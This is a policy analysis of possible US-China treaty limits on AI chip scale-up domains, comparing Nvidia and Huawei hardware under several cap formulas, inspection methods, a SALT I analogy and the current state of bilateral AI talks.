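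| Equal total bandwidth | *nb* ≤ 64.8 TB/s | 185 (278) | 72 (1,080) | 64 (128) | 36 (1,260) | 0.26, then 0.10 |
| Bandwidth per unit of compute | *b*/*q* ≤ 60 GB/s per petaFLOP/s | 384 (576), links 74% slower | 72 (1,080) | 1,024 (2,048), links 88% slower | 72 (2,520) | 0.53, then 0.81 |
| Equal percentage cut | *nq* ≤ half of the older system's | 192 (288) | 36 (540) | 144 (288) | 15 (525) | 0.53, then 0.55 |
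| Functional cap | *nr* ≤ 576 TB/s | 180 (270) | 72 (1,080) | 144 (288) | 27 (945) | 0.25, then 0.30 |

A company whose system is already below the limit keeps its design. For example, the compute cap would allow 720 Ascend 910Cs, but a CloudMatrix has only 384. The bandwidth row assumes that companies keep their links at full speed and remove chips, although they could keep the chips and slow the links. The row uses the lower estimate for the 910C's link and Huawei's roadmap figure for the 950's.

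The functional cap needs a reference task. Here the task is to read all the parameters of a 5-trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, in 8.7 milliseconds, which is as fast as 72 Blackwell chips can do it. Doing this in the same time takes 180 Ascend 910Cs, 144 Ascend 950DTs or 27 Rubins. A real treaty would also have to specify the number of users, the length of their conversations and the time chips spend communicating, which this calculation omits.

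### One chip generation later

If both companies are capped at the same number of chips per domain, Nvidia's domain compute more than doubles from one generation to the next, while Huawei's grows by a third. The cap doesn't freeze capability in general, because chips can still improve, and the gap could even narrow again. With Huawei's figure for the Ascend 960 and Epoch AI's central estimate for Rubin Ultra, the ratio of Huawei's domain compute to Nvidia's would return to 0.10 in 2028. But Huawei could catch up only through better chips, which US export controls hold back. A count cap therefore in effect freezes China's way of compensating, which is to add chips.

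The cap on bandwidth per unit of compute doesn't require anyone to remove chips, but it restricts Huawei at least as much as a cap that does. An Ascend 910C could use only 90 GB/s of its link, less than the 100 GB/s that each Nvidia chip has outside its rack, so Huawei's 384 chips would be linked too slowly to work as a scale-up domain. Nvidia could raise the bandwidth of Rubin's links from 1,800 to 2,100 GB/s and still comply.

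Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for training implies that the compute that can usefully share one layer varies with *b*²/*q*, where *b* is a chip's bandwidth and *q* its performance. If the treaty fixes *b* at 60*q*, this becomes proportional to *q*, so the ratio between the two sides is the chip-quality ratio, as it is under a count cap. A looser limit would not fix the problem, because no single number constrains both companies. A limit of 500 GB/s per petaFLOP/s would not restrict the Ascend 950, but it would allow a Rubin chip 17,500 GB/s, nearly ten times what it has.

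An equal compute cap freezes the capability of both sides' domains. Their older-generation domains already fit under it, but with the newer chips Nvidia has to shrink its rack from 72 chips to 30, and Huawei has to cut the Shanghai machine from 1,024 to 540. After that, better chips would make a domain cheaper and use less electricity, but they could not increase its total compute. Negotiators would be hiding this freeze if they described the ceiling only as "today's level" without saying that it bans the next rack.

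Under a cap on total bandwidth, Huawei's permitted compute falls by more than half when it adopts its newer chip. The Ascend 950 has nearly three times the link speed of the 910C but only a third more compute, so it uses up the allowance faster. Nvidia's permitted compute rises by 17%. If both companies slowed their links to keep more chips, the cap would hold only the total traffic in a domain at today's level. This freeze would be explicit in the text and apply to both sides' networks, but it would hurt the side that has to spread its work over more chips.

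The equal percentage cut keeps Huawei at about half of Nvidia's domain compute (the 0.55 in the table comes from rounding to whole chips). The treaty would state the absolute level at which it freezes both parties, but probably not that it also freezes their ranking. The effect depends on what the percentage applies to. If each side halves its number of chips instead of its compute, Huawei gets 192 and Nvidia 36, and with the newer chips the ratio falls from 0.53 to 0.30. If the percentage applies to whatever each side would have built without the treaty, the cap freezes no one, but inspectors couldn't verify that baseline because the machines wouldn't exist. Companies would also have a reason to exaggerate their plans. A cap at half of the Atlas 950's advertised maximum would allow 4,096 chips, four times as many as the machine in Shanghai had.

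A functional cap holds both sides to the same speed on a reference model, even as chips improve. It therefore explicitly freezes their performance on one task, which the treaty has to name. AI can still improve, because a later model of the same size may be much more capable. The choice of task would be contentious because it changes how many chips Huawei is allowed. If the task is producing answers, which depends on memory bandwidth, Huawei gets 180 Ascend 910Cs to match Nvidia's 72 chips. If it is reading prompts, which depends more on compute, Huawei could get as many as 720.

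### What peak compute leaves out

The compute cap comes closest to treating the two sides equally, but only in peak arithmetic. Epoch AI warns that the H100-equivalent does not account for memory, software, domain size or the type of work.

Differences in memory cause the largest errors. The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same compute and so count as the same number of H100-equivalents, but the 950PR reads memory at 1.6 TB/s and the 950DT at 4 TB/s. For the reference task above, 144 of the 950DT do the work of 360 of the 950PR. Comparisons between companies also depend on whether compute or memory bandwidth is measured. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 gives 3.4 times as much 4-bit compute per dollar as the 950DT but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI also projects that in 2028 Huawei, using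 only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, will produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia but 3.2% as much memory bandwidth.

Two domains with equal compute can therefore differ greatly in how fast they serve models. Under the cap of 1,080 petaFLOP/s, a domain of 540 Ascend 950DTs could read memory at a total of 2,160 TB/s, compared with 660 TB/s for a domain of 30 Rubins. The Ascend domain could in principle read a very large model more than three times as fast, if its network could keep up.

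The choice of precision can decide whether the cap binds at all. A treaty could truthfully be described as setting the limit at the level of Nvidia's GB300 rack whether it used the rack's 16-bit or 4-bit rate, but the 16-bit rate would cut a CloudMatrix 384's domain compute by 40%, while the 4-bit rate would not reduce it.

Software is even harder to account for in a treaty. Huawei's is immature, but it could improve without any change to the hardware. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese developers, short of chips, push Ascends to their limits, find faults in the software and help Huawei fix them. If that happened, a ceiling that compensated Huawei for poor software today would be too generous in a few years.

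### What an inspector could check

A chip count avoids most of these problems because an inspector can open a rack, count the packages and follow the cables, without a performance test or access to the owner's models. The other designs need more than this kind of inspection. The table lists plausible ways to check each quantity and to cheat on it, but nobody has tried any of them in a treaty.

| Quantity | How inspectors might check it | How an owner might cheat |
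|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Count packages and trace cables | Hide chips or links, or put more dies in each package |
| Compute | Identify the chip and run a test program | Install firmware that slows the chip during the test |
| Link bandwidth | Count ports and send traffic at full load | Disable ports and turn them on later |
| Speed on a reference model | Watch the model run | Use poor software on purpose |
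| Baseline for a percentage cut | Check purchase records and installed machines | Build or order oversized systems before the treaty |

Under a compute cap or a functional cap, a company gains if its chips look weak, because weaker chips earn a larger allowance. Neither Huawei nor Nvidia published its specifications with a treaty in mind, but the allowance still depends on which figure is used. The compute cap allows 540 Ascend 950s at Huawei's roadmap rate of 2 petaFLOP/s, and 606 at the 1.78 on its product page. If that rate turned out to be a sparse figure, with the dense rate half as high, the allowance would double. Using Nvidia's headline rate of 50 petaFLOP/s for Rubin would instead reduce its allowance from 30 chips to 21.

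The US and Chinese governments would need a laboratory that both trust, or one each, to test samples of every chip type. The tests might reveal company secrets, such as how many units on a die are defective, while a count of packages reveals much less.

The secure hardware that O'Gara and colleagues describe for pods could also help inspectors count the chips in a domain. But they warn that new hardware features take a long time to reach commercial production, so a treaty signed soon would have to rely on human inspectors checking cables. Counting is easy only once the treaty has defined a chip and the boundary of a domain.

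### What each side could object to

Neither government has published a position on domain caps, so the objections in this part are reconstructions, except where they are based on an official's words.

China's strongest objection would be to an equal chip count. It would say that Washington first restricted the equipment for making better chips and now wants to restrict the use of more chips, which closes both routes to equal performance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September 2026 summit that fairness between the two countries includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". He was describing the relationship as a whole, but Chinese diplomats could easily apply his words to a cap that leaves Huawei with 6% of Nvidia's domain compute.

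A Chinese negotiator would probably prefer the compute cap but still ask for changes, because matching Nvidia's 30 Rubins with 540 Ascends takes more power, more optical parts and much more memory, which is scarce. China could also ask for extra peak compute to offset lower utilization, but the United States would not want to reward a company for poor software.

The United States could object to a compute cap just as easily. The treaty would allow China domains with 18 times as many chips and three times as much memory bandwidth as Nvidia's, and would rely on Huawei for the specifications. It would also remove much of the benefit of better chips, where American companies lead. Google would lose far more than Nvidia, because a ceiling of 1,080 petaFLOP/s would cut a TPU 8t superpod from 9,600 chips to 85.

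Washington may not accept equality. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American AI laboratories needed to maintain their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that holds this view would ask for a cap that preserves the lead, as both the count cap and the equal percentage cut do.

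The American complaint about verification is valid, but it applies to both sides' chips, and testing could reduce the uncertainty. The Chinese complaint about the count cap is harder to resolve because the formula itself creates the disadvantage, so inspection would not remove it.

### SALT I and unequal numbers

The United States and the Soviet Union had to weigh quantity against quality in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Their Interim Agreement of May 1972, part of SALT I, froze launchers for long-range missiles for five years at unequal levels. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,618 launchers on land, against 1,054 for the United States, and have up to 950 on submarines, against 710. (For land-based launchers the text only stopped new construction and gave no totals. The figure of 1,618 was an American estimate.)

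The Nixon administration could accept lower numbers partly because the agreement left out two American advantages. The United States had more heavy bombers, and it had begun to fit its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as MIRVs. In a domain cap, a launcher corresponds to a chip and its warheads to the chip's compute. The agreement limited *n* but not *q*, and it allowed a higher *n* to the side with the lower *q*.

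Many in Washington disliked the visible inequality. When Congress approved the agreement later in 1972, it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that any future treaty not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. The Soviet advantage in launchers also began to look more dangerous in 1973, when the Soviet Union started testing its own MIRVs, since its largest missiles could lift heavier loads than the American ones.

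At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to equal limits of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers per side. No more than 1,320 of these could be launchers for missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). Critics complained that such high ceilings would let both sides keep adding warheads. The formula became the basis of SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified.

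A treaty that gave Huawei a fixed, larger number of chips would have the same problem. Suppose it allowed 720 Ascends for every 72 Nvidia chips, because the GB300's chip is ten times as fast as a 910C. With Ascend 960s, Huawei's 720 chips would have about 2,800 petaFLOP/s, more than a Rubin rack. A fixed ratio is fair only while the gap in quality stays the same, and chips change much faster than missiles did. Judging by the Jackson amendment, Congress might also object to 540 Chinese chips against 30 American ones, whatever engineers said about compute.

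The comparison is limited because satellites can't see how chips inside a building are connected. They could see missile silos, which is one reason the negotiators counted launchers and not warheads. But SALT II had a rule that would suit chips. If a country had tested one type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. A domain treaty could rate every chip at the highest speed that any chip of its type has reached, so that slowing some of them down in firmware would not increase the allowance.

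### Ceilings that move

Scheduled increases would keep a compute cap from becoming a permanent freeze. If the ceiling started at 1,080 petaFLOP/s and doubled every two years, it would allow 43 Rubins after one year and 56 Rubin Ultras after two, so Nvidia would still have to shrink its rack. If the ceiling doubled every year, it would allow 61 Rubins after one year and 113 Rubin Ultras after two, by Epoch AI's central estimate of their speed. Nvidia could then return to a full rack by the second year. By setting a schedule, the parties would also state openly how much growth they will tolerate. But they would have to choose it before they knew how fast chips would improve, and if the ceiling rose too fast, it would stop limiting anything.

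Review dates deal with that uncertainty by letting the parties reset the cap later. Five years, the term of the Interim Agreement, would be too long for hardware that both companies plan to replace every year or two. The rule for a failed review matters as much as the date, because the party it favors can refuse to agree. That is the party that benefits from a freeze if the old cap continues, and the party that wants to expand if the cap lapses.

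Another remedy is a reference chip, against which the treaty rates all others. If a domain may hold 72 reference chips or their equivalent, a party with chips of compute *q* may use

*n* = 72 × *q*<sub>ref</sub> / *q*

If the GB300's chip is the permanent reference, this cap is equivalent to the compute cap and freezes capability on both sides. If the reference is always the newest chip on sale, Nvidia keeps 72 chips in every generation, and Huawei's allowance of Ascend 950s rises from 540 to 1,260 when Rubin becomes the standard. Neither side is formally frozen, but Huawei builds in groups of 1,024 chips, so the allowance beyond 1,024 might be of little use. Nvidia, an American company, would also control when the allowance rises, since it decides when the next chip goes on sale.

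Negotiators could split the difference between a count and a compute cap by using the square root of the ratio:

*n* = 72 × √(*q*<sub>ref</sub> / *q*)

Under a square-root rule with the GB300's chip as the reference, Huawei would get 227 Ascend 910Cs against Nvidia's 72 chips, and its domain compute would be 0.32 of Nvidia's. With the newer pair, Huawei would get 197 chips and Nvidia 47, and the ratio would be 0.24. Each side would keep part of the benefit of a better chip. There is no technical reason to prefer a square root to any other compromise, and the rule still requires inspectors to know *q*.

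Sublimits follow the Vladivostok approach more closely. A treaty could limit a domain to 2,520 petaFLOP/s and, within that, to 1,024 chips. This would permit both the Rubin rack and the machine that Huawei showed in Shanghai. It would limit later domains to 646 Ascend 960s or 66 Rubin Ultras, so both sides would give up planned systems. The compute limit restrains the side with better chips, while the chip limit gives inspectors something they can count and prevents a very large domain of chips rated below their true performance. Both limits would still need a schedule or a review to avoid freezing both sides' capability.

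A treaty could also leave ordinary domains unrestricted and allow each country the same quota of large ones. If each could have 100 domains above 1,080 petaFLOP/s, the American quota would cover only about three days of Rubin production, at Nvidia's rate of more than 1,000 racks a month. The number of Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for this year would fill about 310 machines of the Shanghai size, so China would have to shrink or give up about two thirds of them. The United States would therefore lose far more large domains than China would, mainly because it has far more chips.

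Of these options, the compute ceiling with a chip sublimit, a published schedule and a short review period best answers both complaints about disguised freezes. It lets Huawei make up for weaker chips by using more of them, up to a stated limit, and lets Nvidia benefit from stronger chips over time. But it is the most complicated option to negotiate and inspect, and the United States would still have to give up Google's pods or win a separate allowance for them.

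### What the US-China dialogue covers

The United States and China have a forum where they could raise such a cap, but nothing they have published suggests that they have. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) listed an AI dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced the same two steps in nearly the same words, though it calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither text mentions chips, domains or any limit on hardware.

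Later statements concern how people use and test AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested the talks could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In a November speech, he added testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

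Washington treats chips as a matter for its own export controls. In the same interview, according to AsiaOne, Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that the "proper chip restrictions" would be in place. The Commerce Department had tightened those restrictions, including the rules on renting chips abroad, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new curbs to test the countries' improved relations. The United States imposes these limits on China, whereas a domain cap would require the United States to accept inspection and possibly smaller racks of its own.

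Experts told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that the two countries might agree to notify each other of incidents but are not expected to discuss comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, pointed out that even notification would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argued that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

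Trump has also said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. Any domain cap would fit that description. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, Yeni Şafak reports, and might prefer to discuss limits there. An incident channel could still be useful preparation for a cap, since both governments would have to name technical staff and agree on what counts as a reportable event. Comparing the chips inside each other's data centres would require much more trust.
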